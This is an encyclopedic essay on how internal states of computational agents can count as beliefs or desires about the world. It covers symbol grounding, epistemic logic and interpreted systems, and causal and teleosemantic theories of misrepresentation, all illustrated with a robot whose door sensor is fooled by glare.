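# The grounding problem for beliefs and desires in computational agents

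## What it means to ground a belief or a desire

The grounding problem for beliefs and desires is the question of what makes an internal state of a computational agent a belief, or a desire, about something outside the agent. For example, a robot's controller may contain a variable that its programmer named "door open". The programmer knows what the name means, while the controller has a stored value, a process that changes it, and some effect of the value on the motors. The problem belongs partly to the philosophy of mind, as a special case of the old question of how any mental state can be about anything, and partly to computer science, where researchers since the late 1970s have described machines in terms of what they know, believe and want.

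The agent runs in a loop. Its sensors turn some part of the environment into an observation, which changes the agent's internal state. That state determines an action, the action changes the environment, and the sensors produce the next observation. The agent's local state is everything recorded inside it at one moment, and its sensory state is the part of the local state that the sensors produce directly. The global state consists of the local states of all agents and the state of the environment. An agent can base its actions only on its own local state.

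Describing such a loop in mental vocabulary is easy, probably too easy. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour one can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. *Agents as Intentional Systems*, part of a 1994 survey of agent theories, repeats an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham: a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want current. This description is consistent with everything the switch does, but Shoham objects that it adds nothing, because we already understand the mechanism. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had argued in 1978 that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us predict or repair the machine.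 These are sensible rules for when to ascribe beliefs, but they leave a theory of grounding to explain why the switch's state would be a belief about our wishes rather than about the position of a finger.

### Belief, desire and knowledge

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are mental states with a proposition as their content. The same proposition, such as that the door is open, can be the content of a belief, a desire or a fear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides the attitudes into belief-like and desire-like ones by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, and it is true if and only if the world is as the agent believes. The world is supposed to match a desire, and the desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be as the agent desires.

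The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, and Sobel and Copp (2001) retell it in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If both include "butter" but the basket contains margarine, the detective can correct the error in his record by editing it, while the shopper cannot fix anything by editing his list.

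Sobel and Copp do not think that this contrast can serve as an account of what belief and desire are. One difficulty is that a belief and a desire can both fail to match the world. Suppose one agent believes that the door will be shut tomorrow, another wants it to be shut tomorrow, and tomorrow it is open. The usual reply is that revising the belief repairs the first mismatch, whereas calling the desire a mistake repairs nothing. That seems right, but it assumes an idea of what each state is supposed to do, and in a program something has to determine that. A stored sentence "the door is shut" might be a record or a target, depending on how the rest of the program uses it.

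Knowledge differs from belief in its relation to truth. *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution* (Nagel, 2017) starts from the philosopher Timothy Williamson's definition, on which an attitude is factive if, necessarily, one can have it only to truths. Knowing, realising, noticing and seeing that something is so are factive. Thinking, hoping, expecting and even being sure are not, so strong conviction does not make an attitude factive. "Alice thinks that she is late, but she is wrong" is an ordinary remark, while "Bob knows that he is late, but he is not late" sounds like a contradiction.

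On the standard view, knowledge entails true belief, but true belief does not entail knowledge. A wishful thinker who believes that her lottery ticket will win may turn out to be right without having known it. Nagel also discusses an agent who sees a ball go into a basket but does not see someone take it out again. The agent no longer knows that the ball is in the basket, although nothing has happened inside her. She still has the same belief, and it will still lead her to reach into the basket for the ball.

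Nagel argues from this that belief is a single type of mental state, true in some outward circumstances and false in others. Some developmental psychologists instead treat false belief as a special type of state. Nagel's topic is how people read one another's minds, but the point also applies to machines. If true and false beliefs are states of one kind, it is not enough for an account of belief to tie the true ones to the facts that produced them. It must also explain what the same state is about when it is false.

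### Two problems with one name

Two literatures use the word "grounding". The one better known in cognitive science concerns symbol grounding, or what connects a system's internal symbols to the things they stand for. The psychologist Stevan Harnad coined the term. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) defines a symbol system as one that manipulates physical tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. The tokens combine into strings, and an observer can assign the whole system a consistent meaning. The problem is that this meaning comes from the observer, as the meaning of a book comes from its readers.

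Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads from one string of unfamiliar characters to another. Someone who already speaks a language would find this difficult but might manage it, since cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would have no hope, and Harnad thinks a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position. One reply is that the symbols need only be connected to the world "in the right way", but Harnad answers that finding the right way is very nearly the whole problem of cognition.

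Harnad's own proposal builds up from the senses. The lowest level consists of iconic representations, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sensory surfaces. A system can tell two inputs apart by comparing these copies. The next level consists of categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things they might be confused with. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features. A name such as "horse" attaches to a category, and names can then be combined. A system with grounded names for horses and stripes can define a zebra as a horse with stripes, and could in principle recognise a zebra the first time it encounters one.

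At the lower levels of Harnad's proposal, the link between an icon and its object is purely causal, and the icon no more means the object than a camera's image does. Reliably producing the name "horse" in front of horses does not yet amount to stating that they are horses. The name belongs to what Harnad calls "an inert taxonomy" until it can combine with other names into propositions. He counts the meanings as the system's own only if its names can combine in this way and it can also discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

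Even in a system that passed this test, a grounded string for "horse with stripes" would have a content that the system might believe, want, or merely entertain, and Harnad's scheme does not explain the difference. Error raises a second problem, because a mule in fog may set off the horse detector, and the causal chain then runs from the token back to a mule.

Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if we can interpret it in terms of some concrete computational model. Without such an interpretation, he argues, we cannot claim that the theory expresses properties of real systems. The theorist's own words, such as "believes" and "desires", must therefore correspond to something in the states and runs of a program. This requirement is independent of whether the system's symbols are anchored in its surroundings. A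 theorist might define "believes" exactly over the states of a program whose symbols have meaning only for its programmer, and a robot might have well-anchored symbols even though nobody could say which of its states were beliefs.

Symbol grounding and computational grounding both have to account for false belief. Both tasks look manageable when the agent's state matches the world, because the symbol can be taken to stand for whatever is producing it, and the theorist can define "believes that the door is open" as being in the state that open doors produce. But if the agent is in that state in front of a shut door, symbol grounding has to explain why the state is still about the door's being open, even though an open door did not cause it this time. Computational grounding has to find a property of the program that can properly be called belief and that can be present when its content is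 false. A definition that takes the content from the actual state of the environment rules out false beliefs.

### Possible worlds

Most formal theories of agents express knowledge and belief with possible worlds, a method the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962. Wooldridge's *Logical Foundations*, a set of slides for his textbook on multiagent systems, explains it with a card player who holds the ace of spades and wants to work out what her opponents hold. She lists every way the cards could have been dealt, then crosses out the deals that conflict with what she knows. Each remaining deal is a world she considers possible, and she believes whatever is true in all of them.

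For example, a dealer has a smaller deck with only an ace, a king and a queen. He gives one card to the player and one to her opponent, and puts the third face down on the table. There are six possible deals. If the player looks at her card and sees the ace, two deals remain possible, one where her opponent has the king and one where he has the queen. He lacks the ace in both, so she believes that he lacks it. He has the king in only one, so she believes neither that he has it nor that he doesn't.

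Formally there is a set W of worlds and an accessibility relation R between them. A world v is accessible from a world w if an agent in w might, for all its attitude rules out, be in v. Then:

*The agent believes p at w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w.*

The clause for knowledge has the same form but uses its own relation. The method also applies to other attitudes, including desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) credits Hintikka with the principle that any propositional attitude divides the worlds into those that accord with it and those that don't. The worlds that accord with a desire are those in which the agent has what it wants.

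The attitudes differ formally in the conditions they place on R. Suppose the player has misread her card and is really holding the king. The deals she leaves open are still the two in which she has the ace, so the actual deal is not among them. The semantics represents false belief this way, but it cannot represent knowledge this way, because whatever an agent knows at a world is true at that world. For knowledge, then, every world must be accessible from itself, as the modal logic textbook *Logic 2* points out. Other principles also correspond to conditions on R. In the table, □ stands for "the agent knows that" or "the agent believes that".

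| Axiom | Formula | Condition on R | Knowledge | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, truth | □p → p | Every world is accessible from itself | Yes | No |
| D, consistency | □p → ¬□¬p | From every world some world is accessible | Yes (follows from T) | Yes |
| 4, positive introspection | □p → □□p | If v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w | Yes | Yes |
| 5, negative introspection | ¬□p → □¬□p | If v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v | Yes | Yes |

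Logicians call the system with all four axioms S5, and they call it KD45 when T is left out. *Logical Foundations* presents S5 as a common choice for idealised knowledge and KD45 for idealised belief. Whatever follows from propositions that are true in all accessible worlds is also true in all of them, so the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, along with every logical truth. This property, called logical omniscience, is a defect of the idealisation because no robot with a finite memory has it.

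Axiom 5 is also doubtful for knowledge in any agent with imperfect senses. The player who mistakes her king for the ace does not know that she has the ace, since she does not have it. But she does not know that she lacks this knowledge, because she thinks she has the ace. Together T and 5 force R to be symmetric, and *Logic 2* argues against symmetry on the assumption that we have some non-trivial knowledge of the external world. One can keep S5 by adopting a much stricter reading of knowledge, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which an agent knows something only if its information rules out every possibility of error. A player who could mistake a king for an ace then never knows by looking that she has an ace, even when she has one.

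All this works once R is given, but the definition doesn't specify where R comes from. *Logical Foundations* counts it as an advantage that the method "remains neutral on the cognitive structure of agents", and for a logician it may well be. But anyone who wants to know what a particular machine believes needs a way to determine R, and the obvious place to start is the machine's sensors.

### A door and a fallible sensor

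Consider a robot facing a door. The door is either open or shut, and there is either glare on the robot's sensor or none. The sensor delivers one of two readings. It reads "open" if the door is open or there is glare, and it reads "shut" otherwise. Two facts that can vary independently give four worlds:

| Door | Glare | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Open | None | "open" |
| Open | Glare | "open" |
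| Shut | Glare | "open" |
| Shut | None | "shut" |

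## How sensory states carry knowledge of the world

Three of the four worlds produce the reading "open", and one produces "shut". We might define the accessibility relation R using these readings, so that one world is accessible from another exactly when both produce the same reading. The possible-worlds definition of knowledge then applies directly to the robot, without anyone having to interpret its variables. Researchers in robotics and distributed computing developed this idea in the 1980s.

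### Situated automata

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, complained that artificial intelligence had settled on a very limited idea of what it is for a machine to know something. On the prevailing view, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence that expresses the fact, or if it could derive such a sentence from others that it stores. This leaves the grounding problem where it was, since someone still has to say what the stored sentences mean. Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, starts from the relation between the states of a machine and the states of its environment over time. The 1994 survey of agent theories has a part called *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, which quotes the definition that he and Leslie Kaelbling gave in 1990. In plain words:

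*A machine in a given state carries the information that p if and only if p is true in every situation in which the machine is in that state.*

Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) point out in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* that knowledge defined by a correlation between a machine's states and conditions in the world can satisfy the axioms of S5 even if the machine stores no formulas.

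To use a program called RULER, a programmer specifies what the inputs mean (whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining), which facts always hold (whenever it is raining, the ground is wet), and how the world changes (wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out). The programmer also specifies what an output should mean, for example that the ground is wet whenever the output bit is on. RULER then compiles a circuit whose output has that meaning.

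If the circuit had a second input bit that was on whenever the sun was out, it could be a single memory cell. The cell switches on when the rain bit is on, and off when the sun bit is on and the rain bit is off. After the rain stops, the cell stays on until the sun comes out, so it still carries the information that the ground is wet even though no sensor measures the ground. The circuit makes no inferences while it runs, because the compiler made them all beforehand.

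However, "provable" in the 1986 title is conditional, because RULER can guarantee the meaning of the output bit only if the programmer was right about the inputs. If a spider can short-circuit the rain sensor, the cell will sometimes be on when the ground is dry, and the compiler cannot detect this.

### Knowledge as sameness of local state

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, gave the idea a general form. They write a global state as a list ⟨e, l₁, …, lₙ⟩, with e for the environment and one l for each of the n agents. A run is one complete way in which the system could evolve over time, and the system itself is simply a set of runs. Then:

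*An agent knows p at a global state s if and only if p is true at every global state of the system in which the agent has the same local state as in s.*

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi later developed this definition at length in a textbook with Yoram Moses, *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). Computer scientists usually call its models interpreted systems, because each one combines a set of runs with an interpretation that fixes which basic propositions are true at each global state. Wooldridge, reviewing the textbook in *Book Reviews*, already called this reading of knowledge familiar.

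Knowledge of this kind is always true, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose the agent knows p at s. Then p is true at every global state in which the agent has the same local state as in s.
2. The agent has the same local state in s as in s, so p is true at s.

In the general possible-worlds method, a logician has to impose the condition that every world is accessible from itself, but here it follows from the definition. The other axioms of S5 also follow, because having the same local state is an equivalence relation. It divides the global states into groups, and in any global state the agent considers possible exactly the states in the same group.

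For the door robot, there are two groups of worlds, one for each reading. Only one world produces "shut", so a robot with that reading knows that the door is shut and that there is no glare. Three worlds produce "open", and in one of them the door is shut but there is glare. A robot with that reading therefore knows only that the door is open or there is glare.

The proof holds however good or bad the sensor is. If the sensor breaks and always reads "open", all four worlds give the robot the same local state. It then knows only what is true in all four, which includes nothing about the door. As long as the model includes the fault, a worse sensor reduces what the robot knows but never makes that knowledge false.

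This notion of knowledge is stricter than the ordinary one. If a door is open and there is no glare, most people would say that a human observer can see that it is open, even if glare might have fooled her on another day. The robot does not know that the door is open, because it can get the same reading when the door is shut. Nagel's agent sees a ball go into a basket and misses its removal. Nagel holds that she knows where the ball is until someone takes it out. By Fagin and colleagues' definition, she did not know even before the removal, because her local state is the same before and after it.

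### From the environment to the local state

The definition is indifferent to how the agent came to be in its local state. Wooldridge and Lomuscio (2000), in *Reasoning about Visibility, Perception, and Knowledge*, divide the route into stages. Their VSK logic distinguishes what is true of the environment, what is visible to the agent, what the agent perceives and what it knows, and they characterise the possible relations between these in terms of the agent's architecture. For a single agent, one can write the stages as three functions:

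- *vis* takes a state of the environment, e, to the set of environment states that nothing reaching the agent could distinguish from e.
- *see* takes this set to an observation.
- *next* takes the agent's old local state and the observation to its new local state.

One step of the agent's loop is then l′ = next(l, see(vis(e))). Each stage has its own operator, and all three operators have the same form. Vp ("it is visible that p") is true if p holds in every state where vis has the same value as in the current state. Sp ("the agent perceives that p") is true if p holds in every state with the same observation, and Kp ("the agent knows that p") is true if p holds in every state with the same local state. The two-line proof works for all three, so anything visible, perceived or known is true in this logic.

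A function loses information when it gives the same output for different inputs. Each function has an axiom that fails when this happens. In the table, p stands for any fact about the environment at the moment of observation.

| Function | Information is lost when | Axiom that fails |
|---|---|---|
| vis | Different environment states have the same effect on the agent's surroundings | p → Vp |
| see | Visibly different situations produce the same observation | Vp → Sp |
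| next | Different observations lead to the same local state | Sp → Kp |

Suppose the door sensor is a light meter that reads "open" above some threshold. An open door lets in enough daylight to exceed the threshold. Glare is much brighter and drowns out the light from the doorway, so the same light reaches the meter whether the door is open or shut. The controller copies each reading into memory. The next table gives the most that is visible, and the most that the robot perceives and knows, in each world.

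| World | Visible | Perceived and known |
|---|---|---|
| Door open, no glare | The door is open and there is no glare | The door is open or there is glare |
| Door open, glare | There is glare | The door is open or there is glare |
| Door shut, glare | There is glare | The door is open or there is glare |
| Door shut, no glare | The door is shut and there is no glare | The door is shut and there is no glare |

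When the door is open and there is no glare, the light that reaches the meter would be enough to show that the door is open, but the meter gives the same reading that it would give under glare, so Vp → Sp fails. A meter with a third reading for very bright light would let the robot know that the door is open. No meter will help in the two worlds with glare, because the position of the door makes no difference to the light. There p → Vp fails, and the designer has to shade the sensor or give the robot another way to examine the door, such as touch. A programming error might also store "open" in memory whatever the meter reads. Sp → Kp would then fail, and the robot would know nothing about the door even when it was shut and there was no glare.

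Some logics of perception leave out these losses. Van der Hoek, Iliev and Wooldridge, in *A Logic of Revelation and Concealment*, assume that each agent perceives some subset of the system's true-or-false variables completely and correctly. If a modeller includes "the door is open" in the robot's subset, the robot always knows whether the door is open. To represent a fallible sensor, the modeller would have to make the sensor's reading the variable that the robot perceives, and state separately how the reading depends on the door and the glare.

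### Memory

In this chain, Vp → p and Sp → Vp always hold, since no function can restore a distinction that an earlier one has lost. Kp → Sp can fail, because *next* also takes the old local state as an input, and that state can contain information the current observation lacks.

Suppose the door does not move while the robot waits in front of it, although glare may come and go. The robot reads "shut" and, a moment later, "open". If its controller keeps only the latest reading, the robot knows only that the door is open or there is glare. If the controller keeps both readings, the robot knows that the door is shut, because only a shut door can produce the reading "shut", and that glare produced the later reading.

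A long series of "open" readings, by contrast, gives the robot no new knowledge about the door, because a shut door under constant glare would produce the same series. But if the modeller can assume that glare never lasts more than ten readings, eleven "open" readings in a row would let the robot know that the door is open, provided its local state can keep count. This knowledge comes partly from the readings and partly from the assumption about glare, much as RULER's memory cell depends on the assumption that wet ground stays wet.

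Fagin and colleagues call an agent's knowledge cumulative if its local state always encodes the whole sequence of local states it has been through. In general this requires unlimited memory, so a machine with finitely many states will eventually forget things.

### Information that the agent cannot use

A state of the robot carries far more information than anyone would call its content. The "shut" reading carries the information that the door is shut, that there is no glare, and that 17 is a prime number. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, so the robot can count as knowing things that are of no use to it.

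For example, suppose the door has a keypad below a display showing a very long number, the product of two primes, and the lock opens when someone types in the smaller prime. The robot's camera records the number. The code is the same in every global state with this recording, so by the definition the robot knows the code, even though its program cannot factor numbers. Robert Moore, who analysed the link between knowledge and action in the 1970s, proposed that an agent can bring something about if there is some action that it knows will bring it about, so on his account the robot can open the lock. The slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* criticise Moore's theory on similar grounds, calling its definition of ability "somewhat vacuous" because the theory inherits logical omniscience.

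Fagin and colleagues accept the consequence, though they acknowledge that philosophers have rejected S5 as a model of human knowledge partly for this reason. Their own notion of knowledge is external, meant for a designer reasoning about a system, and they state that a process cannot answer questions on the basis of such knowledge. Wooldridge still counts omniscience as a problem in his review. The 1995 textbook partly addresses this problem with a notion of algorithmic knowledge, which covers only what an agent can compute.

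The external notion seems adequate for checking whether a design gives an agent enough information for its task. It works less well as a first step towards belief, because a belief is supposed to affect what the agent does. RULER's memory cell meets this requirement because a designer can connect it to a motor. The robot at the keypad has the code only in the sense that someone with a better program could extract it from the robot's memory.

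### Which global states there are

The definition refers to every global state of the system, so what an agent knows depends on which global states the system has. Fagin and colleagues show that this dependence can be subtle. Two robots, Alice and Bob, observe their environment and then exchange honest messages. Suppose the only feature of the environment that matters is whether it is raining. Could Alice be unsure whether it is raining, yet know both that Bob knows it is raining if it is, and that he has not ruled out rain if it is dry?

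The axioms of S5 allow this, but there is an argument that it cannot happen. Suppose p is false. Bob could then tell Alice that he does not know p, and Alice would conclude that p is false, because Bob would have known p if it were true. The robots would have discovered the weather just by talking, although neither had any information about it beforehand. This is impossible, so p must be true. The same argument works at every global state that Alice cannot distinguish from the actual one, so she knows p, which contradicts the supposition that she is unsure.

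Now let p be the fact that the communication line between the robots is working. Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that the line is working, but Alice does not know whether her message arrived. She does know that if the line is down, Bob cannot tell whether it is down or she sent nothing. The argument ruled out this state by assuming that Bob's reply could reach Alice even if p was false, but that assumption fails when p is about the line.

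Fagin and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the argument: the robots never forget, the environment alone determines which initial states each robot can be in, and the environment doesn't affect what happens afterwards. If all three hold, S5 is still correct but needs an extra axiom to be complete. If a modeller drops any one of them, S5 is complete without that axiom.

A cruder mistake is to leave out a global state. Suppose the person modelling the door robot doesn't think of glare and includes only two global states, an open door with the reading "open" and a shut door with the reading "shut". In her model, a robot that reads "open" therefore knows that the door is open. Now suppose the real robot faces a shut door, and glare produces the reading "open". The modeller looks up this local state and concludes that the robot knows the door is open. The proof that knowledge is always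 true remains valid, but it applies only to global states in the model, and the robot's actual situation is not one of them.

One can reply that the modeller was wrong about the system and the definition is not to blame. A shut door with glare is a global state of the system whether or not anyone has written it down. An engineer who leaves a resistor out of a circuit diagram will calculate the wrong current, and nobody counts this against Ohm's law. This defence of the definition seems fair. The formal model also makes the error easier to find. Wooldridge (1992), in *The Logical Modelling of Computational Multi-Agent Systems*, repeats Kurt Konolige's observation that formal models force us to make our assumptions plain, and here the bad assumption is a set of missing rows in a table.

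However, the reply presupposes a fact about which global states the system really has, and it is not obvious what this fact would be. If every logical possibility counts, any reading can occur in front of any door, and the robot never knows anything about its environment. Restricting the list to physical possibilities does not help much, because a short circuit could produce the reading "shut" in front of an open door. Once the modeller includes this possibility, the robot no longer knows that the door is shut, even when the sensor works perfectly. The definition does not allow for degrees, so a fault that occurs once in a million readings rules out knowledge as completely as one that occurs every other time. If only normal conditions count, the robot can again know that the door is shut, but someone has to decide which conditions are normal, and these could include glare if the door faces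 the afternoon sun.

If the content of a robot's sensory state depends on a list of alternatives, and the list depends on the designer's purposes, then part of the content comes from the designer, much as a book's meaning comes from its readers in Harnad's comparison. A designer can accept this, since her job is to decide which faults the robot should withstand. It is more of a problem for anyone who hopes that the sensors alone will connect the robot's states to the world.

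Adding or removing global states also fails to give the robot a false belief. Suppose glare makes the robot read "open" in front of a shut door. If the model includes glare, the robot has the true information that the door is open or there is glare, a version of the disjunction problem in philosophy of mind. If the model omits glare, it also omits the situation the robot is in. Neither model contains a global state in which the robot believes the door is open when it is shut.

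## How an internal state can be wrong about the world

When glare makes a robot read "open" in front of a shut door, we would like to say that it has made a mistake. For that, the reading has to mean that the door is open. But on the crude causal theory, an internal state represents whatever causes it (states of type R represent Cs if and only if Cs cause Rs). Since open doors and glare both cause the reading "open", it means "the door is open or there is glare". The reading is then true every time it occurs, so the theory can't count the glare case as a mistake.

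The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty, the disjunction problem, well known in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a person who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Under the crude theory, anything that produces an internal state becomes part of its meaning. If the paper produces the same state in her that cats do, that state means "cat or crumpled paper", and she was right.

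Causal theories also have trouble with distance. They must explain why the reading is about the door and not the light, even though the door affects the meter only through the light. A theorist could remove the disjunction by taking "open" to mean "bright light is on the meter", a single condition that covers both open doors and glare, but then the reading is still true when glare causes it. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both problems at once "the hard problem" for purely probabilistic causal theories.

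One repair, proposed by Dennis Stampe in 1977, is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. A tree usually adds a ring each year, so under normal conditions twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a terrible season can leave a tree one ring short. For the robot, normal conditions would mean no glare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports an objection of Fodor's that applies here. Even if "open" means "the door is open" when there is no glare, why should it still mean this when there is? Its meaning could just as well change with the conditions, so that under glare it means "the door is open or there is glare". The theory needs the meaning to stay the same, because the robot can be wrong only when there is glare.

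### Carrying information and representing

Fred Dretske distinguished indication from representation, which the crude theory treats as the same. A state indicates that something is so, or carries the information that it is, if the probability that it is so, given the state, is one whenever certain background conditions hold. In a neighbourhood where doorbells ring only when a visitor presses them, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them too, and a ring would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication cannot be false, just as knowledge defined by sameness of local state cannot. Representation must allow for error, because a state can represent the door as open when it is shut.

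In 1981 Dretske tried to explain how indication becomes representation by appealing to a learning period. Suppose an engineer trains the robot with the blinds down, so that only open doors produce the reading "open", and corrects it until it responds reliably. On his account, the reading now means that the door is open. If someone raises the blinds after training, any "open" reading that glare produces is false.

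Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops. His deeper objection was that if someone had raised the blinds just before training ended, glare would have produced the reading "open" then too. So we could equally say that the robot learned to detect "open or glare" and that no glare happened to come up. The engineer surely meant to teach it about doors, but the theory can't appeal to her intention, because that is itself a mental state about doors, and the theory was supposed to explain how any state comes to be about anything.

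In Dretske's later theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure, and the same column could serve as a pressure gauge. Which of the two it measures depends on its function. A state can be wrong because it can fail to perform its function. It acquires that function when learning or selection recruits it, because of what it indicates, to control some movement.

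Dretske himself saw a difficulty with this. Some ocean bacteria contain magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. If we hold a bar magnet nearby, we can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria have misrepresented their surroundings if the function of their magnets is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but the magnets worked correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The same problem arises for the door sensor, since we can describe its function as indicating open doors or as indicating bright light.

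Dretske replied that determinate content requires an ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If a robot can learn to recognise open doors by touch, sound and other means not yet settled, there is no fixed list of signals that its state could be about instead of open doors. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, so the list does eventually become fixed. Dretske later dropped this ability as a requirement for content, which brought back the question of how innate perceptual systems can represent distant things.

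Dretske's strict definition of indication causes a more practical problem. If glare produces the reading "open" even occasionally during training, that reading does not indicate an open door, so training cannot recruit it for indicating one. Dretske can appeal to background conditions again, but someone then has to specify them without mentioning what the robot is trying to detect.

### Asymmetric dependence

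Fodor's own solution uses neither normal conditions nor functions. His idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses, while correct uses do not depend on mistakes. Foxes can make us think "dog" only because dogs do, but dogs would still make us think "dog" if foxes never did. In outline, a state means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not cause the state only because the other thing does.
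3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the law about Xs would immediately break the others.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation does not mean food.

To test this on the robot, suppose somebody breaks the law linking open doors to the reading "open" by hanging a black curtain behind the door, so that opening it no longer lets in daylight. Open doors then stop producing the reading, but glare still produces it. Glare therefore does not depend on doors as the second condition requires, and "open" does not mean that the door is open. Open doors and glare both produce the reading only because they put bright light on the meter, and the curtain shows that bright light would still produce it if open doors did not. By Fodor's test, the reading therefore means "bright light", so the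 robot is right when it reads "open" in front of a shut door in glare.

Fodor discussed this problem in 1990. Real perceivers detect things in many ways, so one might object that the robot is too simple. Yet adding a microphone that picks up noise from the corridor when the door is open seems to leave the robot's state with no meaning at all, because no single law remains on which all the others depend. Open doors would still produce the state through the microphone if the meter stopped responding to light, and bright light would still produce it if doors stopped affecting either instrument.

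Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a different objection. An electrode in the brain could presumably produce almost any brain state, whether or not dogs or foxes also cause it. In the robot, a loose wire could produce "open" without any light. If such causes are always possible, nothing satisfies the second condition. One might answer that the wire and the glare matter only because somebody built the robot to detect doors, but that is a dependence on the past, which the third condition excludes.

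### What selection favoured

Teleosemantic theories keep Dretske's appeal to functions and usually explain functions by history. The function of a heart is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing that. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not their function because the noise did not help anyone survive. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood even if it cannot do so.

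The standard example is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving, including a pellet rolled past it. Two theories disagree about whether the frog's visual state is false when it snaps at the pellet. Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the system that uses the state, here the one that controls prey-catching. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food where they snapped, so the state means that there is frog food there, and the pellet makes it false. Karen Neander's theory starts from the system that produces the state. The frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to nutritional value. On her theory the state means roughly "something small, dark and moving", and the pellet makes it true. A frog with damage to its thalamus may try to catch an experimenter's hand,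 which is an error on both theories.

Fodor took disagreements of this kind to show that functions are indeterminate. If flies and small dark things always went together where frogs evolved, he argued, selection could not have favoured detecting one over detecting the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes: hearts were selected because they pump blood, even though pumping always comes with noise. This is correct but does not settle the frog's case, because the frog caught flies by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both properties helped cause its success. The theories therefore need a further rule. On Millikan's, the state represents what had to be true for using it to benefit the frog, while on Neander's it represents what the visual system responded to.

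These theories apply to the robot if a factory generates controllers at random and copies whichever ones get their robots through doors. Driving forward on the reading "open" got a robot through only when the door was open, so on Millikan's theory the reading means at least that the door is open. On Neander's theory, the content could be the door or the light, since the meter responds to both. She proposes that the content is the more distant cause if selection favoured responding to the nearer one as a means of responding to the distant one. Here, responding to light was a means of responding to open doors, not the other way round, so the content is the open door. On both theories, then, an "open" reading caused by glare is false when the door is shut.

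Suppose a robot's sensor indicates that a door is open, but someone has left a trolley in the doorway. The trolley stops the robot just as a shut door would. On Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on the conditions needed for the system to use it successfully, so the theory may imply that the reading means "the way is clear", which is false here. Critics consider such contents too specific. For example, a frog doesn't benefit from catching an infected fly, or even a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby, but it would be odd to say that the frog represents the absence of infection and crows.

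David Papineau begins with desires. On his theory, the content of a desire is the effect for which selection favoured it, and the content of a belief is the condition that must hold for acting on it to satisfy the desire. For example, someone wants food and goes to the fridge. If the trip can satisfy her desire only when there is food in the fridge, then the belief she acts on is that there is food in the fridge. The theory has the advantage of giving beliefs and desires different jobs, which Harnad's grounded symbols lacked. But a desire that nobody has had before has no history of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a desire to dance around a magnolia tree with two carrots for horns. Papineau can reply that people build new desires from concepts that acquired their contents in older ones, but he then has to explain which desires work this way.

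Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, objects to any definition of truth in terms of successful action. Suppose a map represents Bielefeld if and only if following it normally gets you where you want to go in the city. Then the fact that the map represents Bielefeld cannot explain why it gets you there, because that only repeats the definition. Similarly, if believing that the door is open is just being in a state in which driving forward normally succeeds, the belief cannot explain why the robot should drive forward. Butterfill notes that Millikan accepts this consequence. Her position seems tenable for a robot, since an engineer mostly wants to know when a state is false, but it gives up explanations that we ordinarily expect beliefs to provide.

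### A duplicate without a history

If content depends on history, then something without the right history has no content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself that forms by accident and behaves so much like him that his friends cannot tell the difference. Teleosemantics implies that Swampman has no beliefs or desires, which many people find hard to believe.

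Dretske answered by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his Toyota Tercel, exact except that the needle of its "gas gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel in its "tank". He says that we have no basis for calling the gauge broken, even if we are tempted to, because nobody designed it to do anything. Millikan and Neander instead compare belief to water, whose nature people had to discover. A liquid could look exactly like water without being water, and Swampman could likewise seem to have beliefs without having any. Intuitions about him would then not settle whether he has beliefs.

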